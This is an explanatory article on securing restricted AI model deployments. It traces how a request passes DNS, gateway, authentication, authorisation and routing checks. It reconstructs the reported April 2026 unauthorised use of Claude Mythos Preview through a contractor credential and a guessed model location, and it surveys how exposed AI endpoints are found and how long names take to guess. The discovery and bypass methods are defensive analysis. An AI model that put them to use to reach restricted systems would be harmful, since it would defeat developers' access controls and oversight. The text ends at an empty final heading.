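# Protecting restricted AI models from unauthorised users who find unlisted endpoints

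## What a restricted AI deployment is and how a request reaches it

A restricted deployment is a running AI model that its developer intends only for named people or organisations. The model runs on servers operated by the developer or a cloud company. Much as with a public model, a user's program sends a request to an endpoint (a network address at which software accepts requests) and receives an answer. The difference is in the checks a request must pass before it reaches the model, which determine whether an outsider who guesses the address can use the model. Tech Brew reported in *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) that in April 2026 a group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview after guessing its web address, although the AI company Anthropic had offered the model only to several dozen organisations.

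### Why a developer restricts a model

The best-known restricted models are restricted because they are skilled at breaking into computers. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cybersecurity as dual use, because the ability to find and fix a flaw is also the ability to exploit it. Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most cyber work, and security professionals who want fewer blocks have to apply.

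Anthropic's current example of a restricted deployment is Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that it shares one underlying model with Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to the public. Fable has classifiers, programs that screen requests, which block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic is therefore restricting a configuration more than a separate model, and an outsider who reached Mythos 5.2 would mainly get a version without Fable's blocks.

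OpenAI announced a restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The model specialises in finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. OpenAI released it first to a small number of approved customers, out of concern that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber*.

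Developers also restrict access to a model while they test it. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI was preparing its flagship model Astra for release, it gave the full cyber capabilities to a small group of "alpha testers" and planned to widen access once it was satisfied with the model's behaviour among them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers also rely on outside evaluators to look for dangerous capabilities before a launch. These evaluators need a working connection to a model that the public cannot yet use.

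Some restrictions are contractual. A customer may adapt a model to its own data and want nobody else to call it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers do this on Bedrock, its platform for running AI models. AWS's *InvokeModel* shows that the full identifier of such a custom model includes a twelve-digit account number. Contracts also bind those who have access. For example, OpenAI forbids organisations in its cyber access programme from reselling access or passing it on to their own customers.

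Restrictions can be short-lived. Anthropic released a public model of the Mythos class, with safeguards, less than three months after limiting the original to a handful of organisations, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An intruder benefits partly from early access, which becomes less valuable as public models catch up.

### The ways in

The simplest route is the developer's own API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other software. But a restricted model usually has more than one route. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, participants in the early-access programme of that name could use Mythos Preview through the Claude API, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, so four companies handled requests to the same model.

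Cloud platforms also make their own access decisions. AWS limited Claude Mythos Preview on Bedrock to "an initial allow-list of organizations", according to *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). To use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber on Bedrock, a customer must first get OpenAI's approval and then make a separate access request to AWS, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*. OpenAI and AWS therefore each keep a record of who has access, and someone has to keep the two records consistent.

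A vendor environment is a set of systems run by an outside contractor, evaluator or supplier, through which people can reach a developer's models. It may give access to a model with fewer safeguards than any customer gets. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators can measure the upper limit of a model's abilities by querying a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, and by switching off the classifiers. This access makes an evaluator's login more useful to an intruder than an ordinary customer's.

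Some users reach a model through another product. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a code-scanning product, even if they are outside the verification programme. OpenAI invites partner companies to build approved capabilities into their own tools, or to run them as a managed service in which the partner's staff do the work and the customer receives the result. In these arrangements the product calls the model, typically with its own credentials, so it must restrict which users' requests it forwards and what they may ask for.

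Finally, requests can come through the developer's internal tools, such as test pages, dashboards and chat programs for staff. Writing in The Hacker News, Ashley D'Andrea of Keeper Security warns that teams often treat internal endpoints as safe by default and leave temporary test endpoints running. She describes a known weakness, but her warning doesn't establish how common it is, because she gives no figures and her employer sells access-management software.

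Each route can have its own address, credentials and list of permitted users. Strict checks on the developer's API do little to protect the model if a contractor's login gives access to it through another route with looser checks.

### The path of one request

Suppose an engineer at an approved company writes a program that sends GPT-6 Cyber some code to examine. Real services merge or reorder some of the steps below but do broadly the same work.

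**Name lookup.** The program has the service's host name but needs its numerical address, which it looks up in the domain name system, the internet's directory. If the name does not exist, the directory returns an error, the program reports that it could not find the host, and no request reaches the developer. A company can also keep a name in a private directory, in which case an outsider typically gets the same error as for a mistyped name.

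**Encrypted connection.** The program connects to the address, the server presents a certificate to show that it controls the host name, and the two sides agree on encryption keys. After that, an eavesdropper can usually still tell which host the program is connected to, but cannot read the rest of the web address or the contents of the request. A refusal at this stage appears as a timeout, a dropped connection or a failed certificate exchange. It reveals nothing about models, because the program has not yet sent a model name.

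**Gateway.** The first machine to read the request is often a gateway, a server that takes requests from many users and forwards them to models. Refusals at this stage come as HTTP status codes, the three-digit numbers that web servers attach to their replies. According to Anthropic, the network company Cloudflare rejects oversized requests to the direct Claude API with code 413 before they reach the API servers. The limit for ordinary messages is 32 megabytes. A service may also check where the request came from, either at this stage or a little later. OpenAI advises GPT-6 Cyber customers whose requests fail to check that their IP address is on the allowlist.

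**Authentication.** The service now checks who is making the request. The engineer's program sends a credential, usually an API key, which is a long secret string tied to an organisation or project. A valid key establishes only the caller's identity. Anthropic's documentation says the Claude API returns code 401, an "authentication_error", if the key is malformed, revoked or expired.

The service next checks **authorisation**, which here means whether the caller may use the model named in the request. If not, it usually returns code 403. In *Errors*, Anthropic explains that this code means the key lacks permission for the specified resource. Bedrock's message can be more specific. A Korean-language AWS support page on InvokeModel errors gives it as "You don't have access to the model with the specified model ID".

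GPT-6 Cyber shows why authentication and authorisation have to be separate. OpenAI requires a further approval for this model, so a company can have a valid OpenAI key and belong to Daybreak Red, the stricter tier of OpenAI's cyber access programme, and still not be allowed to use it. A service that checked only authentication would give the company access.

Code 404, "not found", may mean that the address is wrong. But *HTTP Error Codes Reference*, an unofficial guide to the Claude API, gives the common cause as "Invalid endpoint or model ID", so a wrong address and a wrong model name would look the same. If a service returns 403 for a real but forbidden model and 404 for an invented one, anyone with a valid key can guess names and learn which models exist. Returning 404 in both cases removes that clue. Anthropic does not specify in its error documentation which code a caller without access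 to a restricted model receives.

**Routing.** Once the checks are complete, the service sends the request to machines that run the model. It may have to translate the model name first. For example, OpenAI's `gpt-daybreak-red-latest` is an alias that points by default to `gpt-5.6-cyber`, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*. Failures at this point concern capacity. Anthropic uses code 529 for an overloaded API, and AWS uses 429 when the chosen model is not ready to serve requests. A caller who gets either code has not been denied permission and may already have passed every access check.

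Help Net Security reported that when Fable 5.2's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves a response from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. The caller is allowed to use Fable, but not for that task.

**Logging.** The service records what happened to the request. Every Claude API response and error message carries a unique request ID, which lets Anthropic trace the call. OpenAI asks customers with failing GPT-6 Cyber requests to send the model ID, the exact error, the request ID and the time. Logging doesn't refuse requests, but a useful log includes refusals from earlier steps, since guessing would produce a run of 403s and 404s for similar names. A request that failed at name lookup will not appear in the API's log.

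### Web address and model name

Many services give all their models one public address and expect the program to name the model inside the request. Others put the name in the address. Here are three requests, reduced to the parts that matter:

```
Claude API         POST /v1/messages
                   "model": "claude-sonnet-5"

OpenAI API         POST /v1/responses
                   "model": "gpt-6-cyber"

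Amazon Bedrock     POST /model/amazon.titan-text-express-v1/invoke
                   "inputText": "Hello world"
```

The model identifier is the string that selects the model. On the Claude and OpenAI APIs, it goes in the request body, and the URL is the same for every model. OpenAI's restricted cyber models use the ordinary `v1/responses` route, so there is no hidden URL to find. In Bedrock's InvokeModel operation, the identifier is part of the URL path. Replacing `amazon.titan-text-express-v1` with another model's name changes both the URL and the model, so guessing the URL is the same as guessing the model name.

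Cloud platforms differ in where a request names the model, and a single Bedrock host can accept the name in either the URL or the body. The endpoint that AWS recommends for new applications accepts InvokeModel requests, which name the model in the URL. It also accepts Chat Completions and Responses requests, two formats that originated with OpenAI and name the model in the body, as AWS's *Making inference requests* shows.

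A deployment can also have its own endpoint. For models from Bedrock's marketplace, the customer creates an endpoint and includes its identifier in the request. A developer might also give a test system its own host name and tell only the testers. Such an address is an unlisted endpoint if outsiders can reach it but nobody has published or documented it. Someone guessing has to find the address before the model name matters. News reports seldom distinguish these cases. Tech Brew's account of the April incident, in which the group worked from Anthropic's naming conventions, fits more than one of them.

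Whether someone guesses an address or a model name, a correct guess only gets the request as far as the service's checks. OpenAI does not keep the names secret. Public documentation lists four for GPT-5.6 Cyber: `gpt-5.6-cyber`, the aliases `gpt-daybreak-red-latest` and `gpt-daybreak-red`, and, on Bedrock, `openai.gpt-5.6-cyber`. The model still requires "separate approval and provisioning". A guess is enough only if the service never checks the caller, or if the guesser already has a working credential and the service fails to check whether it covers the model named.

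### Using a model and stealing its weights

A person who gets through these checks without permission can use the model but does not gain a copy of it. They receive only outputs, and they need the developer's machines to produce each one. To run the model privately, they would need its weights, which are the numerical parameters that training produced, along with suitable hardware and software.

The developer therefore keeps a good deal of control. It can revoke the key, remove the caller from the access list, close the endpoint or tighten the classifiers, and its logs may show what the intruder asked for. These measures don't work against someone who has stolen the weights, who can retrain the model to drop its refusals and use it without leaving a record on the developer's systems. Evaluation arrangements also depend on this difference between using a model and having its weights. Charnock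 and colleagues recommend interfaces that let evaluators examine some of a model's internal workings without receiving the weights.

Some information still crosses the boundary. Charnock and colleagues note that if an interface returns log-probabilities, the model's numerical scores for possible next words, a user may be able to work out details of its architecture. They add that deeper access increases the opportunities for weight theft. An intruder can also collect outputs and train another model on them, which is known as distillation. Revoking access stops only future requests, so an intruder keeps any working exploit the model has already written.

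## How outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Members of a private channel on the chat service Discord reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview without permission for about two weeks in April 2026. One of them had access to Anthropic's models through contract work, and the group guessed the new model's online location. Anthropic later disclosed that contractors had reached Mythos Preview through a vendor environment that month, in what was probably the same incident. The company has given few technical details, so most of the public account of the group's method comes from one unnamed person.

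### Timeline

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026, the day the company announced the Project Glasswing early-access programme. The unnamed person said that the group gained access that same day and had used the model regularly since.

Bloomberg made the story public on 21 April in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Anthropic told the news agency AFP the same day that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Anthropic confirmed the investigation to CBS on 22 April and had found no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

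Anthropic gave more detail on 14 August in its Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the passage. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which they used to access models outside their assigned work. The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, whose staff write and rate examples for training AI models. The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for roughly two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the report on the security blog ai.rud.is, the flaw was in a data collection platform.

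The Discord group does not appear in these summaries, so it is an inference, though a fairly strong one, that the two accounts are of the same incident. Both involve contractors who reached Mythos Preview through a vendor in April, and two weeks from 7 April is 21 April, the day Bloomberg published. The outside tip could even have been Bloomberg's request for comment, though this is not in either account.

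In October Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus a company needs before selling shares to the American public. The Wall Street Journal's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi, lists sophisticated cyberattacks among the risks to the business. Neither that summary nor thezvi's own ten main takeaways mention the Mythos incident, but both are selective, so the filing may still discuss it.

### Who made each claim

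Bloomberg's source asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces long extracts from Bloomberg's article, which indicate that the source was also the contractor whose access the group used. The source therefore knew the method first-hand, but also had a reason to make the group look harmless. They said the group's members wanted to play with new models and had not run any cybersecurity prompts, but also that the group chose tasks such as building simple websites partly to avoid detection.

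The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to support the source's account, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). A live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model at that moment, but much weaker evidence of when the access began, how the group got it or what else it did with the model.

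In its April statement, Anthropic referred only to "a report claiming unauthorized access". By August it had confirmed that contractors reached the model, and it said nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

Some claims about the access came from two outside experts, neither of whom is reported to have examined the systems involved. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes an email from Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, who said the users got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that if a random online forum could get access, China already had it. Lindner was guessing from how easily the group seemed to succeed.

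| Claim | Who made it | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| The group could use Mythos Preview | Unnamed source | Screenshots and a live demonstration |
| Access began on 7 April | Unnamed source | Fits the two weeks in the Risk Report, if the incident is the same |
| The Mercor breach exposed Anthropic's naming format | Unnamed source | None given |
| The group ran no cybersecurity prompts | Unnamed source | None given |
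| Access ran through a vendor environment | Unnamed source and Anthropic | The two agree |
| Nobody took weights or reached customer data | Anthropic | None given |
| Changing a model name was enough | Shane Fry | None given |
| China already has access | David Lindner | None given |

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic also reviewed logs of the contractors' use and judged the risk to be low. That judgement appears in the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so it gives little evidence of whether anyone used the model for hacking, the danger that led Anthropic to restrict it.

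### The reported route to the model

According to the extracts on Slashdot, the source had evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor for another company. Through that company, the source had permission to use Anthropic models and the evaluation software, so the group started with an account that Anthropic's systems already recognised.

The group uses its Discord channel to look for news of unreleased models, and members use bots to search GitHub and other unsecured sites for details that developers have posted. The source said that the group knew the format Anthropic had used for the locations of other models, and that a breach at the training-data company Mercor had revealed such details. The group used that format to make an educated guess about where Mythos Preview was, which proved correct and allowed them to use the model.

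Kyars (2026) reconstructs the incident from public reports in the blog post *Mythos* and calls it "mostly a permissions bug". He compares the system to a building where the contractor had a key, someone else had a map showing that the rooms had predictable names, and the key fit the room that mattered. He argues that a well-designed system would have returned a 403 or 404 error even to someone who guessed the endpoint's name correctly.

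The short version, in which outsiders "guessed the URL", leaves out the contractor's permission, which got them past authentication.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits people to train and evaluate AI models for several leading developers. The attack on Mercor began when a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in a common format. A second group, Lapsus$, then used the compromised tool to target and break into Mercor, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Tampering with software that the victim trusts and runs is called a supply-chain attack.

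The attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including job applicants' profiles and personal information. They also claimed to have source code, databases and data related to the virtual private network Mercor's staff use for remote access, according to Kyars, who cites a Cybernews report. Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. It now faces several class-action lawsuits, and Meta has paused its contracts with the company.

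Mercor handles data from AI developers, so it is plausible that its files showed how Anthropic names its models. But the only stated evidence is a claim by Bloomberg's source, who is not reported to have said which files contained the details. The source also described a format used for other models, so the leak may not have contained Mythos Preview's address. The group also had bots, so the leak may have been only one of several clues.

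The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes the leaked information as publicly available. If so, anyone who found it could have made the same guess, but only someone with a working Anthropic credential could have used that guess.

### What the accounts leave open

It is unclear whether the group guessed a URL or a model name. Bloomberg's source referred to the model's "online location", which The Next Web described as a URL and Fry as a model name. Kyars found no credible public source that gives the address or identifier. On a service such as Bedrock's InvokeModel, the model name is part of the URL, so guessing one means guessing the other. If the group changed only a name inside a request, it used an address that the contractor could already reach, and no hidden endpoint was involved. If it guessed a separate address, that endpoint accepted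 an account that Anthropic had issued for other work. The API key that Anthropic described is consistent with both versions.

Sources differ on whose credentials the group used. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they belonged to the member who worked for a contractor. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* refers to shared accounts and API keys at vendors with access for penetration testing. Slashdot's extracts of Bloomberg's article don't include that detail. In Anthropic's August account, contractors obtained a key by exploiting a flaw.

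The first and last versions could both be true if a contractor logged in to the data collection platform with their own account and then used the flaw to extract a more powerful key. Anthropic has not said that this happened. If it did, the popular account, in which the group needed only a login and a lucky guess, leaves out the software flaw that someone also had to exploit.

Bloomberg withheld the name of the vendor through which its source had access, for security reasons. The reports do not identify this vendor as Mercor, which they describe as the source of the naming details. Anthropic referred to one vendor environment in April, while the August summaries refer to contractors at "vendors".

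The source claimed the group could also use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". Hackread noted at the time that there was no confirmed evidence of this. The Risk Report partly supports the claim, since it says the contractors used several models outside their assigned work, but the summaries name only Mythos Preview and do not say whether the others were unreleased.

**When access ended.** Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, but he was repeating what Bloomberg had reported two days earlier. Anthropic knew of the claim by 21 April, when it issued its statement. If the Risk Report describes the same incident, its 90-minute figure implies that access ended by about 21 April. The summaries of the report give no exact day.

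### Where a single control could have stopped the group

Anthropic has not described the checks it had in place, so what follows is inference from the reported chain.

If Mythos Preview had had an unpredictable name, the leaked format would not have helped outsiders find it. Underhill recommends unpredictable endpoints in his general advice after the incident. This would have been the easiest fix and probably the weakest, because the name would have protected the model only until someone posted it or a contractor saw it on a screen.

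Anthropic says the contractors used models outside their assignments. If the service had checked each request against a list of who was assigned to each model, it would have refused Mythos Preview to anyone not assigned to it, even after a correct guess. This control depends less than any other on which version of the guess is true.

If the key belonged to the data collection platform and not to an individual, many contractors may have shared it, and it would have had to cover every model that any of them evaluated. Checking the key alone would then have let the request through. To block it, Anthropic would have needed to know which contractor was behind each request, or to issue a separate key for each project.

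The obvious remedy was for the platform to keep the key on its server and never send it to a contractor's browser. Accepting the key only from the platform's servers would have been a useful second barrier, since a copied key would have failed on a home computer. But that might not have been enough here. According to ai.rud.is, the access ran through the vendor environment, so the requests may have come from a permitted place.

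Underhill also lists multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code or a hardware key. This would have stopped someone who had stolen the contractor's password, but not the contractor, who could supply both proofs. A credential tied to one device would have prevented other members of the channel from using a copy, although the contractor could still have typed in prompts for them.

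The last opportunity to limit the access was an alert on the group's first request. Flagging any vendor account that called a restricted model outside its assignment could have cut the access from two weeks to hours, even if the group asked for nothing suspicious.

### How serious the incident was

Several commentators took the incident as proof that restricted release had failed. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that controlled release had failed "at its weakest link" before the model's capabilities became an issue. He said it took only a contractor, a URL pattern and a guess on the first day. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) similarly stresses that the group used ordinary, well-known techniques. On this view, selecting trustworthy partners gave Anthropic little protection because a contractor elsewhere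 could reach the same model.

Lindner argued instead that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. This may be a fair warning about large partner lists, but it does not explain the April incident. The outsiders reportedly got in through a vendor, and a shorter partner list would have left that route open.

The milder reading is that a few curious people built some websites and Anthropic quickly cut off their access. No public evidence contradicts this. Nobody has reported an attack carried out with the group's access, and Anthropic found no sign that its core systems were affected. The Next Web judged in April that the incident undermined the logic of the restricted release "without entirely defeating it". The organisations in Project Glasswing still had a head start over almost everyone else.

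The outcome seems to have been mild, but only partly because of Anthropic's controls. The 90 minutes began when Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, by which time Mythos Preview had been exposed for about two weeks. According to The Next Web, the model ran during those weeks without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. If the source is truthful, the group chose to avoid hacking. People with worse intentions could have been in the same position. Anthropic acknowledged in the Risk Report that, before April 2026, a malicious actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

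thezvi thought biological misuse unlikely and worried most about distillation. A group collecting answers for that purpose could also have avoided cybersecurity prompts, so the harmless-looking requests that Bloomberg's source described would not rule it out. There is no public evidence that it happened.

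## How unlisted addresses are found and how hard they are to guess

Outsiders rarely need much ingenuity to find an unlisted endpoint. Ordinary internet software routinely records and publishes many addresses, and a name that follows a pattern may take only minutes to guess. A long random address is practically impossible to guess, but it no longer protects the endpoint once a copy leaks.

In March 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, a security lapse left unpublished details about the model in a publicly accessible database. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune was the first to report that the model existed. Nobody has reported that the database held an address for the model, but even a leaked name can help someone guess one.

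### How addresses become public

The Discord group reportedly relied on predictable names. Staff tend to name servers after their purpose so they can remember which does what, and anyone who has seen a few of a company's addresses can often guess the next. Guessing names also works on a large scale. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied three model hubs, websites where developers publish AI models and small apps that run them. The official list on one hub, Replicate, contained 5,325 apps. The researchers found 25,340, partly by trying the names of 5,000 leading GitHub accounts as usernames, which means the official list left out about four in five. The apps were public, so the researchers bypassed no checks.

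Public certificate logs can reveal a host name that nobody would have guessed. The organisations that issue website certificates record nearly all of them in these logs so that site owners can spot any that an impostor has obtained. Each entry lists the host names the certificate covers, so a team that gets an ordinary certificate for a test server also publishes the server's name, often before anyone has used the server. A wildcard certificate avoids this because it covers every name under a domain without listing them.

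However, a wildcard certificate does not keep the name out of DNS (domain name system) records. Passive DNS services record the lookups that visitors' computers make and let their customers search them. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) describes how this exposed apps that people had built with Grok, an AI assistant from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). Each app gets its own host name, for which Grok suggests four random words. In November 2026 the security company Claroc said it had used common discovery methods to find 37,571 of these apps, 35,578 of which opened without a sign-in.

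The names were hard to guess, but that did not matter once they were in a searchable list. The default access setting mattered more. In the account Claroc used, Grok preselected "Anyone with the link" when a user published an app. ChatGPT's app builder limited access to the owner by default, so an outsider who found an app's address in DNS records could not have opened the app.

Programs must contain the addresses they call, so addresses also appear in source code, configuration files and documentation. The Discord group's bots searched GitHub for such addresses, and the group's source said the Mercor breach had exposed others. Deleting an address from a public repository may not hide it, because the repository usually keeps earlier versions of its files.

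Shared links can leak without their users noticing. *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, Tennison's guidance for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, lists many ways this happens. Web addresses appear in browser histories and server logs. A browser may send the next site the address of the page the visitor came from, and some browsers send addresses to their makers to check for phishing. A user can also paste a link into a search engine by accident. Search engines can pick up addresses from any of these sources and show the pages in their results.

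Logs can expose credentials as well as addresses. Using automated analysis, Gu and colleagues flagged 936 apps that appeared to print credentials in logs anyone could read, even though their developers had followed the hubs' official advice on storing secrets. The researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed many of those cases.

Some services return one error code for a name that exists but is forbidden and another for a name that doesn't exist, so a caller can tell when a guess is right. Differences in response time can reveal the same thing. Many model servers also list the models they can run, so a caller who reaches one doesn't need to guess. *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a network of hijacked machines that collected these lists. The lists made up 41 of the last 100 records in its operator's data feed in July 2026.

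### What internet scans have found

An outsider can also find servers without knowing any names. IPv4, the older form of numerical internet address, has about 4.3 billion possible values. A scanner that tried a million a second would cover them all in about 72 minutes. It could still miss an endpoint on a shared server, because the server may respond only to requests that give the right host name.

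*Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the whole IPv4 range, counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than in October 2025. The count covers much more than running models, as 113,926 of the servers ran n8n, a tool for connecting AI models to other software. Censys notes that exposure alone does not prove a system is vulnerable.

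Attackers can use the results of such scans instead of running their own. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that Pillar Security observed through decoy systems in December 2025 and January 2026. The attackers found their targets in Shodan and Censys, two searchable indexes of internet-connected machines, and began trying to exploit an endpoint within hours of it appearing there. They then sold access to other people's AI services at a discount of 40–60%.

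GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for hosting AI models. Two machines accounted for 80,469 of these, or 88%, in the eleven days from 28 December, so the total reflects a few persistent scanners more than a large number of attackers. The two machines tried more than 73 model endpoints with harmless prompts such as "hi" and a question about the number of US states. GreyNoise believes that a professional attacker was looking for misconfigured servers that would pass requests on to commercial models. It judged that a second campaign, which tried to make the decoys contact outside machines, was probably run by security researchers.

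Didier Stevens of the SANS Institute, a security training group, saw the same question about US states in his own data. According to IT Brew, he told readers the senders wanted to find open models, "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them". The April incident involved the same kind of misuse, although these scanners were looking for servers with no authentication.

The security company Intruder started from certificate logs. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, explains that its researchers searched the logs for host names containing common AI terms or the names of popular AI tools. This produced just over two million hosts with about one million exposed services. The Hacker News carried a version of the findings in May 2026 as a piece contributed by Intruder. Marr calls AI infrastructure the most exposed and misconfigured software that the company has investigated,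 but his figures vary greatly from one product to another:

| Software | Use | Exposed to the internet | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Hosting models | 5,200+ | 1,652 | About 31% |
| Langflow | Building AI workflows | 300+ | 25 | About 8% |
| Flowise | Building AI workflows | 2,650+ | 92 | About 3% |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with models | 12,000+ | 24 | About 0.2% |

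The researchers tested Ollama by sending "Hello" to servers that listed a model and counting those that answered. Default settings probably explain much of the difference between products, since Marr found that many AI projects leave authentication off in new installations. He also sees a rising trend from Cisco's 18% figure, published in September 2025, to the Ollama result, but the rise may not be real because the two companies may have sampled different servers.

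*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a higher estimate from Mysterium VPN in September 2026. Its researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. Some of the other 98% may still block strangers from sending prompts, because an application can let anyone load its front page and then ask for a password, a check that a count of HTTP gates could miss.

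Most of these systems belong to organisations that host AI software themselves, so the counts do not measure how well Anthropic, OpenAI or Google protects its own restricted models. Several of the counts also come from companies that sell security products and benefit from alarming numbers, such as Censys, which sells tools for finding exposed systems.

Intruder found 518 cases in which an exposed server offered a well-known frontier model, often one that the server's owner was paying for. The Grok-built apps that Claroc found included 24 by staff at SpaceXSI and its sister company X, some containing confidential business documents. SpaceXSI has since taken those 24 down. They were web pages, not restricted models, but they show that an AI developer's own employees can leave an unlisted address open.

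### How long a guess takes

The time needed to guess a name depends on how many names are possible and how fast someone can try them. Suppose a developer forms each model's address from one of 50 codenames, one of 5 suffixes and one of 90 dates. An outsider who knows this format and makes ten guesses a second could try every combination in under 40 minutes:

```
50 × 5 × 90                     = 22,500 possible names
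log2(22,500)                    ≈ 14.5 bits
22,500 ÷ 10 guesses a second    = 2,250 seconds = 37.5 minutes
```

The second line gives the name's entropy, which measures in bits how many guesses a secret would take. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses. On average, an attacker finds the right name after trying about half the possible names, which takes about 19 minutes.

A well-informed guesser needs far less time. If a news report has revealed the codename, 450 possibilities remain, and trying them all takes 45 seconds. If the address also uses the launch date and the developer has announced it, only the five suffixes are left. A public launch can therefore reveal most of the secret on the day the model becomes available.

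Detailed error messages also shorten the search. If the service confirms the codename first, then the suffix, then the date, an outsider can guess each part separately. That takes at most 50 + 5 + 90 = 145 guesses, or less than 15 seconds.

Limiting the rate of guesses helps, but not enough. The two machines that GreyNoise observed averaged one session every 12 seconds. Even at that slow pace, an attacker could try all 22,500 names in about three days.

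A string of 128 random bits is a different matter, even if the attacker can make a million guesses a second:

```
2^128                                ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 possible strings
half of them, on average             ≈ 1.7 × 10^38 guesses
÷ 1,000,000 guesses a second         ≈ 1.7 × 10^32 seconds
                                     ≈ 5 × 10^24 years
```

This is hundreds of trillions of times the age of the universe. Faster computers would make no practical difference, and the service would have to answer every guess anyway.

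The Grok-built apps fall somewhere in between. If Grok chose each name's four words from a list of 2,000 (an assumed figure), there would be 16 trillion combinations, or about 44 bits. At ten guesses a second, finding one particular app would take about 25,000 years on average. But such names can still be too weak for a service with thousands of apps, because an intruder may be happy to find any of them. About half of the 37,571 apps had names of this type, so roughly one guess in 850 million would hit one. At a thousand guesses a second, that would take about ten days.

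These figures also assume that the string is random. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reported that 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways accepted an example administrator key, which an attacker could look up.

These calculations don't apply to someone who already has a copy of the address. They need only one attempt, so the 128-bit string has zero entropy for them. Lengthening it to 256 bits would not help, because a longer string leaks just as easily.

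### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Many people need to know a system's design, and the design is hard to replace if it leaks, whereas users can quickly change a leaked key.

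The principle implies that the developer of a restricted model should assume outsiders know every host name, web address and model identifier, and then check that a stranger's request would still fail. OpenAI publicly documents the names of its restricted cyber models, which fits this approach. A naming format is part of the system's design, and staff, contractors and customers all see it. Changing an address can break every program that uses it, whereas a developer can replace one customer's key without disturbing anyone else. A company can still keep its internal addresses private, as long as it does not depend on their secrecy.

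Gu and colleagues found that Hugging Face showed the button for reading an app's logs only to the app's developers, but the endpoint behind the button would give any Hugging Face user the logs of any public app. Replicate, another hub, gave the logs for each task a random 26-character identifier. Anyone with the identifier could read the logs, but the researchers found no way to list the identifiers and judged guessing infeasible. If each character is one of 32 equally likely symbols, the identifier has 130 bits of entropy. Replicate's logs were therefore exposed mainly when a developer shared the identifier. A third hub, ModelScope, allowed only administrators to read logs, so a leaked address would not have been enough there.

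### Secret links as credentials

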